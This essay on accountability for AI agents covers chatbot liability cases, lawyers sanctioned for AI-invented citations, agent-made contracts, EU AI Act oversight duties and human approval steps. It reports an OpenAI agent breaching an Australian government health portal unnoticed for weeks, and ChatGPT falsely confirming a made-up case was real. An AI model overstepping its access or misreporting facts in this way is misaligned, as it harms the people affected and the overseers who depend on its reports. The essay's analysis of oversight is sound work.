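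OpenAI should have told the Australian government sooner that its agent had breached a health portal, but the government's own systems also missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the inquiry would also ask why those systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and ministers said the portal held only aggregated statistics. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

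Both organisations had a record of what their agents did. AISI noticed after three days because something in the traffic triggered an alert. OpenAI took weeks because its record was one among billions and went unnoticed until somebody looked. An inventory entry should therefore also state who reads the log and how soon.

### Liability for an agent's statements

Courts and tribunals have mostly held a company or a person responsible for an AI system's statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about the bereavement discount, the Canadian tribunal applied the ordinary rules on negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that the customer lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

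The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot provided. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The airline also pointed out that another page on its website stated the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but by the same reasoning, if the refund shop's agent promised a customer 240 euros by Friday, the shop would have made that promise.

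In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled against him in 2025. The journalist hadn't believed or relied on the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters couldn't show that the company was at fault or that he had suffered a loss.

The regional court in Hamburg took a stricter approach the same year. In a preliminary ruling, it ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. These cases involved different kinds of claim in different countries, so they don't establish a general rule. But a company whose agent deals with its customers is in a weaker position than OpenAI was, because it usually wants them to act on what the agent tells them.

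### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have been firmest with lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a document citing court decisions that didn't exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing improper in using AI for assistance, but the rules require lawyers to ensure their filings are accurate.

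*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) extended this responsibility to people who had only signed a filing. The filing cited nine cases, eight of which were invented. The federal court in Wyoming fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and removed him from the case. It fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing without checking.

In England, the High Court considered a similar problem in *Ayinde* (2025), a judgment covering two cases. In one of them, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The court warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, so it treated the problem as one for organisations as well as individual lawyers.

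It is reasonable to hold a lawyer responsible for a filing she signs, because she can look up each case in a legal database within minutes and knows before she signs that she has to. It is less reasonable to hold a developer responsible in the same way when she is approving her 60th command of the afternoon.

### Contracts that agents make

An agent can bind a company to a contract that no person at the company has read. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds contracts made through electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. Both laws date from around 2000 and did not anticipate AI agents, but they cover them because they use "electronic agent" for any automated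 program.

Under the uniform act, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program can undo the transaction if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the company promptly and return what she received. The rule doesn't protect the company when its own program makes a mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action. It also bars the other party from relying on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this.

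Suppose the refund agent offers a customer 2,400 euros for a lost parcel that cost 240. Under the model law, she could hardly insist on payment, since she would see that the shop couldn't have meant it. She would have a stronger claim to an offer of 260 euros, which could pass for a goodwill gesture. The model law applies only in countries that have adopted it, and elsewhere the result depends on national contract law. The shop's gate wouldn't settle either dispute, because it controls payments, not what the agent promises.

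### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act directly requires logging and human oversight, but mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding access to public benefits. A refund agent probably wouldn't fall into these categories, but an agent that ranked applicants for a job at the shop would.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for some disputes. Moffatt consulted the chatbot in November 2022, and the tribunal decided his case in February 2024. He had a screenshot of the conversation, but a company that had deleted its logs after six months might have had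 nothing to compare it with. The official guidance also goes further than Article 12, which doesn't explicitly require that the system be unable to alter its own logs.

Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A clerk who isn't allowed to refuse a request, or has no time to read it, probably doesn't meet that standard.

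A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, organisations have the text of the Act but no regulators' decisions applying these articles to show what effective oversight means in practice.

### Does naming an approver just assign blame?

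Critics object that a named approver often serves mainly as someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone": a person who had little control over an automated system can end up absorbing the responsibility for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In the experiments on approval prompts, people who had to approve an agent's commands usually missed the dangerous one, which supports the critics' objection.

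NIST warned in August 2026 of approval fatigue and said that relying too heavily on approval can weaken accountability, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. If an employee clicks "approve" on 80 payments a day, the log shows 80 human decisions. A manager or a court could take the log as proof that someone considered each payment.

After examining 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued in 2022 that the policies can make matters worse because they lend legitimacy to flawed systems without fixing them. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts a system.

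One reply from defenders of named approval is that naming an employee doesn't transfer the organisation's liability to her. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, and the tribunal didn't need to identify the employee who had approved the chatbot. The approver's name mainly affects what happens inside the company. But she can still lose her job over a payment she had 20 seconds to consider, and in some professions the individual can also have to pay, as in *Wadsworth*.

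Organisations can also measure whether their approvers are really checking. IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, so the shop could test its staff as well, by occasionally inserting a refund request it knows is wrong, with payment disabled, and counting how many notice. If most approve it, the approval step doesn't work, and the shop can change it before blaming anyone.

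Organisations can also reduce the number of approvals they need. @IT reports that NIST gives the example of a "flight plan", which sets limits on what an agent may do and which a person approves in advance. The person then makes one decision that she has time to consider, and software stops the agent if it leaves the plan. The plan can still be wrong, but the person responsible for it had a fair chance to get it right.

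The objection is right about many approval steps as organisations use them today, but it doesn't show that nobody should be named as responsible. If no individual has to answer for an agent, the people who decide how it runs have less reason to check anything. A fair test of responsibility is whether the named person could have found the error with the evidence, time and authority they had. The lawyers in *Wadsworth* clearly could have, while a clerk who saw only the last four digits of an account number could not.

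When the approver fails that test, responsibility should move to whoever designed her job. The shop's reviewers can decide 50 escalated refunds a day. If the head of customer service sends them 80 and wants them all decided by evening, each refund gets less than two thirds of the time it needs, and the head of customer service is responsible for the errors the reviewers miss as a result. Next to each approver in the inventory, the shop can list how many requests she can handle in a day and what happens to the rest. It should also let her leave a request unapproved when she runs out of time, and hold the payment until someone has reviewed it.
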